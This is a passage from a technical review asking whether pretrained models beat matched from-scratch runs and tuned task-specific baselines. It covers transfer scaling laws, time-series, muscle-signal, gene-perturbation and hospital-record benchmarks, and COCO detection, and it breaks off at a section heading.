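Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet, then averaged their weights in different proportions to make a series of new networks. Averaging the weights of two good networks normally produces a poor one, because the two solve the task in different ways. Here, accuracy stayed level across the series, and a few of the averaged networks did slightly better than either fine-tuned network. Averaging two networks trained from scratch clearly lowered accuracy, even when both had started from the same random weights.

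Researchers call a region of low loss a basin. On clip art, the straight-line distance between the weights of the two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for the two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. The images that a pretrained network got wrong and a from-scratch network got right were mostly ambiguous. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a network with stronger prior assumptions, which are harder to adjust to the new task.

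*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same weights can end up in any of a few basins. A model's basin can indicate how it will generalise to unfamiliar data, so two such models may behave differently in use. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pretraining creates a wide basin of basic language ability. A model keeps those abilities if fine-tuning keeps it inside that basin, and quickly loses them otherwise.

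Weights that improve a large language model's performance on a task can be close enough to its pretrained weights to find by random guessing. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and counted how often this improved performance on a task. The proportion of changes that helped rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved versions got better at one task and worse at others.

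Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. It makes thousands of randomly changed copies of the pretrained network, keeps the 50 that do best on the training examples, and has them vote on each answer. On most tasks it matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of computing for training. But the vote makes each answer take 50 times as much computing, and Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The method would not work on an untrained network.

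The change that fine-tuning needs to make can also be very simple. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the network's internal signal in the same way for every input. Average accuracy across 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 18 language models was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the method trained about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA trained 9.2 million.

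The added numbers are the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that adaptation only activated it. This would explain why familiar language tasks can need so few labels. The explanation works less well for rules that pretraining could not have taught, such as an arbitrary letter cipher. When the researchers reduced trained LoRA corrections to their constant part, the models kept 92% of the gain on rules they already knew, such as returning the last word of a text, compared with 74% on arbitrary rules.

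### The scaling law for transfer

These experiments explain why pretraining can replace task data, but not how much of it. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this at OpenAI for one pair of datasets. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others had first trained on English text. They calculated the effective data transferred for each pretrained model, counting two models as equal when they had the same loss. When task data was scarce, the results followed a simple equation:

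D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, also in characters of Python.
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of words.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For English text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

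Dividing D_T by D_F gives the approximate multiplier on the task data, or how many times larger the dataset effectively becomes. Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. The equation gives:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

The multiplier is 142 million divided by 300,000, or about 475. (In the paper's own plot of this case, the measured multiplier is nearer 1,000, so the equation is only a rough guide to any single point.)

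If the project collects ten times as much Python, or 3 million characters, D_T grows by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5, to 215 million, and the multiplier falls to about 72. A tenfold increase in task data divides the multiplier by 10^0.82, or about 6.6, as long as the data stays scarce enough for the law to apply. Pretraining then replaces more data in total, but less for each character the project collects.

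Larger models, by contrast, benefit more from pretraining. Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies D_T by about 2.4, roughly the same effect as increasing the fine-tuning data a hundredfold. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which gives a multiplier of about 1,800 in the first example.

The law is based on only one target language and one network design. It describes loss on unlabelled code, so it can't predict how many labels pretraining would save. Hernandez and colleagues also did little tuning for small datasets. The multiplier comes from a comparison with a matched run, so it could be lower against a smaller model that suited the data better.

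### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining sometimes made the final model worse when there was plenty of task data. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights, once the Python dataset passed roughly 100 million characters. Small pretrained models still performed worse than those trained from scratch when given 10 or even 100 times the data needed to bring a model to 99% of the performance it would reach with unlimited data.

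Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" because the weights seem to have set and can't absorb new information well. The basin experiments suggest a plausible reason. A model that starts in a region suited to English may stay nearby even when a better solution for Python is further away. Hernandez and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they allow that better training settings might have solved the problem and that large models might behave differently. Ossification therefore mainly concerns people who fine-tune small models on very large datasets, and they should include a from-scratch run in their tests.

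### The transfer gap

The 2021 law leaves out the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, examined it by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints of one language model, saved at different stages of its pretraining. The model was a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. Barnett fitted the results with an equation from earlier work on images:

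L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new task, p the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no model could remove, because the data is partly unpredictable. A, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the 2021 law. G is the transfer gap. As pretraining continues, the term with p shrinks towards zero but G does not, so the loss can never fall below G × f^−β + E, a limit that only more fine-tuning data can lower.

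The largest gap Barnett found, 2.57, was for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional universe. After 143,000 steps, the end of Pythia's pretraining, the term with p is only about 0.05, so on this fit, unlimited further pretraining would remove less than 2% of the remaining removable loss. For recent mathematics papers, the gap was 0.17, and the uncertainty range included zero.

A small gap doesn't always mean the model has learned something useful. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, although Pythia's training data was mostly text. Barnett attributes this to the genome looking almost random to the model, which leaves little to learn from any source. The cap applies only to a model of fixed size. Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps but did not test this. The fine-tuning datasets were also tiny.

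Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a different equation to small image networks with 2.5 to 38 million weights. Their equation adds separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, so extra pretraining removes the same amount of error however much task data a project has, whereas under Barnett's equation it removes less as task data grows. The two equations can't both hold in general, and measured label-efficiency curves are a better guide for any particular field than either one.

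### A theorem on sample complexity

Most earlier mathematical results on pretraining had the same additive form as Yang and colleagues' equation. They implied that more pretraining data lowers the error but does not change the rate at which error falls as task examples accumulate. Barnett's equation also keeps that rate fixed. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, proved that the rate itself improves under certain conditions. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

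The main condition is "caulkability", named after the filling of gaps. A pretrained model can be split into a lower part that extracts features and an upper part that turns them into an answer. The model is caulkable for a task if inserting a small trainable piece, called an adapter, between the two parts gives very nearly the correct answers. The number of examples needed then provably depends mainly on the adapter's complexity, because the frozen parts already do the rest of the computation. So if more pretraining makes ever simpler adapters sufficient, each new task example reduces the error faster.

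Suppose, for illustration, that the error is proportional to n^(−2/3) with one adapter and to n^(−4/5) with a simpler one, where n is the number of task examples. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as many examples with the first adapter and about 18 times as many with the simpler one.

The proof also assumes that the answers lie within a limited range, and that random errors in them are rarely extreme and don't depend on the input. The upper part of the model must respond smoothly, so that a small change in the features can't cause a huge change in the answer. Training must also find the best available adapter, which real training does not guarantee. The theorem covers one adapter in one place, so it doesn't directly apply to LoRA, which changes many layers at once.

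Most of these are standard in the field, but the argument depends mainly on caulkability. Fukuchi and colleagues don't prove that more pretraining makes adapters simpler, and they leave open how to train a model so that it does. They offer two small experiments in support. In one, they adapted two image networks to clip art, and the larger one did best with a single-layer adapter while the smaller one needed a deeper one. They saw a similar pattern when they connected image networks of two sizes to a language model. Gröger and colleagues' constant additions are even simpler adapters, and they were enough for 17 language tasks, but the models could already partly do those tasks.

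## Whether pretraining beats a well-tuned model trained only on the task

Suppose a large network scores 70 on a task when trained from scratch and 80 when it starts from pretrained weights, while a small, carefully tuned model scores 82. Pretraining adds ten points, but the small model is still the better choice. If the large network instead scored 90 from either starting point, it would be the better choice, but the pretrained weights would be unnecessary.

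A developer needs both a matched from-scratch run and a tuned task-specific baseline. Raghu and colleagues made both comparisons on medical images, but many studies make only one.

### Genomics, satellite images and forecasting

Xu and colleagues tested their tuned baselines on more than fifty tasks. For genomics and satellite images, they used an automated search, DASHA, which starts from standard convolutional networks and chooses each layer's filter width and the spacing between the input positions that a filter reads. A wide spacing lets a filter compare letters of DNA that are far apart. DASHA then tries different training settings, keeps the network that does best on validation data, and trains it on the task. The search takes about as much computing as fine-tuning a foundation model, or less.

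For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of earlier values:

x_t = c + a₁x_(t−1) + a₂x_(t−2) + … + a_p x_(t−p)

The main choice is p, the number of past values to use. Earlier tests had made these methods look very poor, but the usual software used only about five past values. Xu and colleagues allowed p to be as high as 512. They chose p with a standard formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra weights, and used a statistical test to decide whether to forecast the values themselves or the changes between them. The largest resulting model has 513 numbers to fit.

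| Field | Measure | Standard model, not tuned | Tuned model | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks | Average error (lower is better) | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The tuned model clearly won only in genomics. Its networks had at most 10.5 million weights, yet it beat a foundation model with 2.5 billion, which scored 0.697. Even the standard, untuned network came close to that score. Much of the tuned model's lead came from one group of tasks, involving chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. When Xu and colleagues averaged each model's rank across the tasks, the tuned model was only just ahead, at 3.69 against 3.81 for the next best.

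On satellite images, three foundation models had higher average scores than the tuned network, by about one point at most. Xu and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the foundation models and got lower scores than the original papers had reported, so the real gap may be a little wider. In forecasting, four foundation models had a lower average error than the tuned autoregression, and the best of them, TTM, was about 2% better. Xu and colleagues call the two approaches competitive, which seems fair, but the phrase "match or outperform" in their abstract is slightly generous for these two fields.

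In forecasting, tuning and fitting the autoregression still took less than a third of the time needed to fine-tune any foundation model once. In genomics, two foundation models overtook the tuned network when only 20% of the training data was used.

These results date from 2024 and leave out every model released since, so they can't show which approach leads in genomics or satellite imaging in 2026. Newer evidence exists for time series, but it concerns classification, not forecasting.

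### Time series with pretrained and random weights

Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of a foundation model's performance came from pretraining. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) measured this for seven models from four families in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*. They used a public archive of 30 datasets, in which each example is a set of signals recorded together and the task is to classify it.

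They trained four kinds of simple classifier on each pretrained network's frozen features, and on the features of five untrained copies of the same network with random weights. After leaving out runs that needed too much computing, they had 183 model-dataset pairs.

Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 percentage points on average. The pretrained model was more accurate in 127 of the pairs, tied in 3 and less accurate in 53. The average gain ranged from 1.43 points for MOMENT-Base to 5.19 for NuTime. After a correction for testing seven models at once, only NuTime's gain was statistically significant. The other gains may still be real, since about 26 datasets per model may be too few to confirm a gain of two points.

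It is surprising how well the untrained networks did. Their average accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 68.9% for the pretrained ones. A random network still turns a signal into hundreds of different numbers, and a trained classifier can pick out the useful ones. (A true matched from-scratch run would also train the network on the task, so it could be a tougher rival than these frozen random networks.)

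ROCKET, a time-series method that uses random filters by design, reached 75.4% on the 24 datasets that every method could handle. Two other specialised methods, Hydra and Quant, both reached 75.2%, and the best foundation model, Mantis, reached 73.1%. The specialised methods ran with their default settings, without tuning. NuTime gained the most from pretraining but came second to last of the ten methods, at 65.3%, so a developer who looked only at that gain would have picked one of the worst models tested.

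The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation models, because their scores are averages over four classifiers and a real project would use the best one. They might also do better with full fine-tuning, which Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did not test.

### Muscle signals

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through sensors, often to recognise gestures. In *EMG-FM-BENCH*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the whole network of each of nine pretrained models on 19 EMG classification datasets and compared each result with a matched run trained from scratch.

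The pretrained version was more accurate in 106 of the 171 comparisons, and the average gain was 3.3 points, but the gain varied widely between models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 19 datasets.

| Model | From scratch | Pretrained, fine-tuned | Pretrained, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-S | 57.4 | 60.1 | 41.9 |
| MOMENT-B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Chronos-2-B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
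| Chronos-2-S | 38.2 | 54.3 | 28.1 |
| UniTS | 37.9 | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| Lag-Llama | 42.6 | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| TimesFM | 31.6 | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| PatchTST | 30.7 | 30.1 | 20.2 |
| BRANT | 20.8 | 22.8 | 18.2 |

Both Chronos-2 models gained about 16 points from pretraining, but neither matched MOMENT-S trained from scratch. For a developer choosing among these models by accuracy alone, the network design mattered more than the pretrained weights.

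MOMENT-B lost 10.5 points, but pretraining may not be the cause. It was the best of the nine with its weights frozen, and fine-tuning made it worse. Wu and colleagues used a shared training procedure and say they weren't trying to get the best score from each model. A gentler method, such as the gradual unfreezing in ULMFiT, might have kept more of what MOMENT-B had learned.

The ranking also changed when the models were tested on people whose signals were not in the training data. Chronos-2-B then scored 43.8% and MOMENT-S 39.0%. Those figures matter more to anyone building a product for new users. Wu and colleagues included a small recurrent network with about 2.4 million weights, which was competitive with much larger networks when all of them started from random weights. They did not search for the best small model, so their results don't show whether a tuned baseline would beat the pretrained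 models.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

The most heated argument is about predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. Biologists can switch a gene on or off, which they call a perturbation, and then measure the expression of every other gene, meaning how much RNA the cell makes from it. There are too many possible experiments to run them all, especially with pairs of genes, so a model that predicted the results would be valuable. Developers pretrained scGPT and scFoundation on gene expression levels from millions of cells, mostly in the hope that the models would learn how genes affect one another.

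Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested these two models along with three other foundation models and two deep networks designed for perturbations, GEARS and CPA. The first dataset comes from Norman and colleagues, who increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

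The rival was a sum. If y₀ is the expression in untouched cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are the levels after changing gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for changing both is:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

For example, if some gene's level is 2.0 normally, 2.5 after changing A and 2.3 after changing B, the prediction is 2.8. This additive baseline learns nothing from the pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured the error as the distance between predicted and observed levels for the 1,000 most highly expressed genes:

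error = √(Σ (predicted − observed)²)

All seven models had a substantially larger error than the sum. Other measures gave the same overall result, including the correlation between predicted and observed changes. The sum by definition can't find pairs with surprising joint effects, but none of the models found such pairs better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

The team then tested the models on genes missing from the training data, using one dataset from Adamson and colleagues and two from Replogle and colleagues. The baselines were the average of all training responses and a linear model that describes each gene and perturbation with ten numbers and fits a matrix to connect them. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. The researchers had asked the developers of the tested models to check the code, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

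Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* and also tested a stronger competing model. On one of the Replogle datasets, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.327 for scGPT, 0.269 for scFoundation and 0.373 for the training average. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.480 using the Gene Ontology, a database of what each gene does. It reached 0.421 using scGPT's pretrained features instead. Those features evidently contained useful information that the fine-tuned scGPT did not use.

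#### The reply about metrics

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) blame the measures used to evaluate the models. Most genes hardly react to a given perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by predicting little change. If a measure gives nearly the same score to a prediction known to be good and one known to be uninformative, it can't rank the models in between.

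They checked 13 measures on 14 datasets against predictions of both kinds. Mean squared error and the usual correlation of changes often failed to distinguish them. Measures that give strongly affected genes more weight did better, as did rank-based measures. On these measures, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and in some cases even the additive baseline. Miller works for Shift Bioscience. The company sees the result as support for using such models to find drug targets, according to Drug Discovery News' *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance*.

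The original critics, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), partly agree. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, slides for an industry workshop, they accept that the usual correlation scores the average too favorably, because many perturbations shift cells in a similar way. But they point out that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model could wrongly predict changes in hundreds of other genes without lowering its score.

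The objection to the measures seems right, but it doesn't show that pretraining helps. Miller and colleagues' claim covers deep learning models in general, which need not be pretrained. The baselines are also uninformative, as the title states, and a random forest with a gene database is a harder test than these.

#### Larger datasets and the knowledge in databases

In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) at GenBio AI, a company that develops foundation models for biology, tried to resolve the dispute with more than 600 models. In most tests, they kept the features frozen and predicted the effect of changing a gene by averaging the known effects of the genes with the most similar features.

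On the Norman data, the results matched the critics' findings. Clear differences appeared on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best features closed 77% of the gap between the training average and the limit set by experimental error. scGPT's features clearly beat a simple statistical summary of the expression data. Features from Geneformer, another cell model, and from a model pretrained on DNA ranked below the training average.

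However, the ten best sets of features all came from existing biological knowledge, such as a database of protein interactions or written descriptions of genes. The most useful input to the random forest of Csendes and colleagues was also what biologists had already recorded about each gene, so the two papers agree on this even though they sound opposed. A project can use this knowledge with or without a model pretrained on cells.

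Later results show no clear winner. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, compared 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 measures, and the ranking depended on the measure. PerturbNet, which they don't class as a foundation model, was best at identifying which genes change. For perturbations of gene pairs, additive and linear baselines often performed best if the training data included at least one of the two genes. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average response as fine-tuning continued. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that COMPASS, a linear method, beat scGPT and two other deep models in cell lines missing from the training data.

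### Health records

Pretraining could plausibly help with hospital records, because a patient's history resembles a text, with diagnoses and prescriptions in place of words. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of predicting eight outcomes from the records in EHRSHOT, a public benchmark. The outcomes included a long hospital stay, a move to intensive care and a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer.

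The simplest method sorts diagnosis and drug codes into 388 groups and counts how often each group appears in the past year and in all the time before that. Each patient's history becomes a row of 776 numbers that preserves almost nothing about the order of events. A standard classifier for tabular data then makes a prediction from that row. The second method uses CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on sequences of medical codes. In the third, one language model writes a summary of the patient's history and another makes a prediction from the summary.

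Gao and colleagues scored each method twice, on the earliest prediction for each patient and on the latest. They dropped hospital readmission from the second scoring because too few patients had returned. In the 15 remaining comparisons, counting had the highest AUROC in nine, the language models in five and CLMBR in one.

This result is only partly a defeat for pretraining. Gao and colleagues tried two classifiers on the counts and reported the better one for each task. LightGBM builds decision trees from the task's data alone, but TabPFN's developers had pretrained it on millions of artificial tables, so some of the wins for counting may have come from a pretrained model. The results are better evidence that simple inputs are enough for these tasks than that pretraining is useless. They are also weak evidence about current language models, since the ones that wrote the summaries had only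 8 and 14 billion weights.

Gao and colleagues didn't train CLMBR from scratch, so its poor results don't show whether pretraining helped it. The multi-hospital study by Guo and colleagues provides more direct evidence on that question.

### How false gains arise

The easiest way to make pretraining look good is to compare it with a weak baseline. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original tests seems to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen, so almost any sensible guess would have beaten it. Some papers also compared their models with CPA on unseen genes, a task CPA was not designed for. The five-step limit in forecasting software accidentally made comparisons unfair in the same way.

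The choice of what to score can have a similar effect. scGPT beat the training average on the 20 genes that changed most, but Csendes and colleagues found that this list often included the gene the experimenters had altered. scGPT receives that gene's identity as an input, and predicting that a switched-off gene will be less active takes little knowledge of biology. When Csendes and colleagues removed the altered genes from the list, scGPT's score dropped.

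Benchmarks can also hide real gains. In the Adamson data, most perturbations affect the same part of the cell, and the typical correlation between the effects of two different perturbations is 0.66. The average response is therefore a good guess for nearly all of them, which leaves even an excellent model little room to improve. How researchers filter the data also affects how well simple baselines perform. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that a simple majority vote for each gene was right 62 to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data.

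Leakage is harder to spot. Developers collect pretraining data in bulk from public sources, and most benchmarks are public. In forecasting, the correct answers are the later values of the series, so a model pretrained on the whole series has already trained on them.

Even a small overlap between the pretraining data and the test can matter. If 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the pretraining data, and the model gets 80% of the new questions and 95% of the familiar ones right, it scores 83% instead of 80%. Those three points are about as large as the average gains in the time-series and muscle studies, although nothing suggests that leakage caused those gains. Comparing the model with a matched from-scratch run doesn't reveal the problem, because the randomly initialized network wasn't trained on the leaked questions, so the whole effect looks like a benefit of pretraining.

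It isn't always obvious what counts as leakage. In tests on unseen genes by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, only a linear model with features from a second perturbation dataset consistently performed best. Those features summarise what happened when other researchers changed the same gene, and for the Adamson data they had even used the same cell line. A laboratory with access to such measurements should use them, so this is useful transfer. But because somebody had already done a very similar experiment, the result isn't evidence that a model can predict the effects of changing genes nobody has ever perturbed.

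### A comparison that would settle the point

A convincing test would give four competitors the same labelled data:

1. The pretrained model, both frozen and fine-tuned, with validation data deciding which version counts.
2. A matched from-scratch run, with its own search for good training settings. Settings that suit fine-tuning may be poor for a fresh start.
3. A tuned task-specific baseline, designed by people who know the field or by a search like DASHA, with as much time and computing for tuning as the pretrained model gets.
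4. A rule so simple that it needs no tuning, such as the training average or the additive sum.

In fields with good databases, every model in the comparison should be able to use them. Otherwise a pretrained model could perform better merely because it had access to knowledge that the small model lacked.

The test data should be newer than the pretraining data, and preferably come from a different hospital or laboratory. This is the only really dependable protection against leakage when developers don't publish their training data. The organisers should also choose the measures in advance and check, as Miller and colleagues did, that each one distinguishes good predictions from uninformative ones. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) describes part of such a procedure for cell models. Its protocol fixes the controls, data splits and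 thresholds for success before anyone evaluates the final test data.

The test would need many datasets, because about 26 were too few to confirm most of the gains in the time-series study. A single project needs less evidence. It can set aside recent data from where the system will run, put equal effort into a small model and the pretrained one, and use whichever does better on that data.

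## Whether the advantage shrinks as labelled data grows

Most researchers expect pretraining to help most when labels are few. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the task's examples, so a good starting point should matter less as the number of examples grows. This is consistent with the scaling law for transfer, in which the multiplier on the task data falls as the data grows. Raghu and colleagues also found that, on retinal photographs, pretraining helped ResNet-50 much less with 50,000 labelled images than with 5,000.

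The gain in accuracy and the saving in labels usually move together, but one can grow while the other shrinks.

### Object detection on COCO

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. Its main training set has about 118,000 images with roughly seven objects each. A detector has to find and name the objects in new photographs. By 2018, developers almost always started detectors from ImageNet weights.

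*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested whether object detectors need to start from ImageNet weights. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the objects and placing the boxes accurately. After 180,000 training steps, a common length at the time, a detector that started from random weights scored 36.8, and one that started from ImageNet weights scored 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the from-scratch detector scored 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1, so earlier comparisons had stopped the from-scratch detectors too soon.

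The longer schedule only partly made up for the missing pretraining. ImageNet pretraining took about 100 passes through 1.28 million images, so the from-scratch detector still processed far fewer images in total. The only other change was to the layers that rescale the network's internal signal. The usual kind works badly when memory limits training to a few large images at a time, a problem pretrained detectors had avoided by reusing statistics from pretraining.

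The team then repeated the test with fewer images. The table gives average precision.

| COCO training images | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

With 10,000 images, less than a tenth of the full set, the from-scratch detector still caught up with the pretrained one, even though the team had chosen the settings to suit the pretrained detector. With 3,500 or fewer, it did not catch up. With 1,000, it matched the pretrained detector on the training images but did much worse on new ones, a sign that it had memorised the training images. A separate search for better settings raised its score only to 5.4.

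These results also show how many labels pretraining saved. With 1,000 images, the pretrained detector scored 9.9, and the from-scratch detector needed slightly more than 3,500 images to match it. Pretraining therefore had the same effect as multiplying the number of labelled images by about 3.5. By interpolation, that multiplier fell to about 1.5 with 3,500 images, and it was essentially 1 by 10,000. The accuracy gap, however, was 6.4 points with 1,000 images and 6.7 with 3,500, and closed only after that.

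PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, looks like an exception. It has about 15,000 training images, yet the from-scratch detector scored 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7. He and colleagues suspect the reason is that VOC images have fewer labelled objects than COCO images, about 2.3 each. The box counts support this explanation. VOC has about 35,000 boxes, between the roughly 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images, where training from scratch failed, and the roughly 70,000 in 10,000 COCO images, where it worked.

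These results all concern an older kind of pretraining. ImageNet labels record what is in a picture but not where it is, and on a stricter measure that requires precise boxes, the smaller of the two main detectors trained from scratch scored one point higher than its pretrained counterpart. Pretraining closer to the task might have kept its lead for longer. ImageNet weights also continued to reduce the computing needed for training after they stopped improving accuracy. With 10,000 images, the pretrained detector reached its best score in 60,000 steps, while the detector trained from scratch took 220,000 to match it.

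### Health records from three hospitals

Guo and colleagues' study of shared weights makes a stricter comparison because it compares the pretrained model with a tuned task-specific baseline. The pretrained model is a 141-million-weight version of CLMBR, which Gao and colleagues also tested. It learned to predict the next code in the histories of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The researchers applied it to 37,960 patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, whose median age was 7, and 44,055 adults at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

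The model predicted eight outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five kinds of abnormal blood result. It made each prediction at midnight on the day of admission, or on the day of discharge for readmission. Its weights stayed frozen, and logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, turned its features into a probability.

The comparison model used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its inputs were counts of the codes in each patient's record, and the researchers tuned it extensively.

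With all the training labels, boosting had a mean AUROC of 0.855 in Toronto. The Stanford model reached 0.880 without further pretraining and 0.901 after continued pretraining on the hospital's records. In Boston the three figures were 0.807, 0.828 and 0.848. Only the version with continued pretraining was significantly better than boosting.

The researchers then trained on smaller sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, doubling the size each time. Half the examples in each set had the outcome and half did not, as far as the supply allowed. They averaged results over 20 samples of each size. They excluded patients in the task's training set from the continued pretraining so that the model could not benefit from having already trained on their records. With 128 examples, the model with continued pretraining matched the mean AUROC of boosting trained on the full training set.

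#### Reading the saving off the curve

The saving in labels is the horizontal gap between two models' label-efficiency curves at the same score. Boosting's Toronto score was 0.855 with its full training set of about 26,600 patients (70% of 37,960). The pretrained model reached that score by 128 examples, which is about 200 times fewer.

That is the largest saving consistent with the data. The experiment has no results between 1,024 examples and the full set, so boosting may have levelled off near 0.855 well before 26,600. If it reached that level with 5,000 examples, the saving would be about 40 times.

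The saving in labels also depends on the score chosen for the comparison. At 0.901, the pretrained model's best score, the saving can't be measured because boosting never reaches that score with the labels available. The curve is also an average over eight outcomes that behave very differently. The table gives the Toronto results with all the training labels. The last column is calculated from the number of cases.

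| Outcome | Patients with it | Boosting | Pretrained | Patients to search for 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 7 days or more | 6,115 | 0.866 | 0.839 | 400 |
| Readmission | 2,275 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 1,100 |
| Anemia | 1,073 | 0.919 | 0.946 | 2,300 |
| Low platelets | 726 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 3,300 |
| Low blood sugar | 459 | 0.880 | 0.918 | 5,300 |
| High potassium | 352 | 0.749 | 0.822 | 6,900 |
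| Death in hospital | 216 | 0.893 | 0.957 | 11,200 |
| Low sodium (hyponatremia) | 92 | 0.783 | 0.957 | 26,400 |

For predicting long stays, boosting scored higher than the pretrained model even when both had every label, so pretraining saved no labels for that outcome.

Long stays are also by far the most common outcome, and the pretrained model's largest leads are on the three rarest. The Boston results are similar, with boosting slightly ahead on the two most common outcomes, long stays and anemia, and behind on the other six. This is good evidence that the advantage shrinks as labelled data grows, if data is measured by the number of patients with the outcome rather than by all training examples. It isn't proof, because the outcomes differ in more than frequency. The scores for the rarest outcome, hyponatremia, are also very uncertain. The Toronto test set would have held only about 14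 patients with it, and the 95% interval for boosting's score ran from 0.579 to 0.957.

#### What "128 examples" leaves out

The 128 examples included up to 64 patients with the outcome. Finding that many is easy for long stays, because about one child in six stays that long. Hyponatremia occurred in 92 of the 37,960 patients, or about one in 410, so finding 64 cases means going through roughly 26,400 records, nearly the whole training set.

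When an outcome had too few cases to fill half the sample, the researchers used every case they had. For hyponatremia, 70% of the 92 cases is about 64, so the model with "128 examples" trained on practically the same cases as the full boosting model. The reduction in labelled data came almost entirely from leaving out some 26,500 patients who never developed the condition.

The researchers kept the validation set at full size, about 5,700 labelled Toronto patients, and used it to choose the classifier's settings. A hospital that copied the procedure exactly would need labels for about 5,800 patients, including those in the validation set, before it tested anything.

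A computer can work out all eight outcomes here from dates and laboratory results already in the record, so the labels took little work to produce. Needing fewer labels would help much more with a diagnosis that a specialist has to confirm by reading each patient's notes. But if that diagnosis is rare, the specialist would have to read the notes of many more than 128 patients to build a balanced sample of 128, and most of those patients would not have it.

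#### The saving in pretraining data

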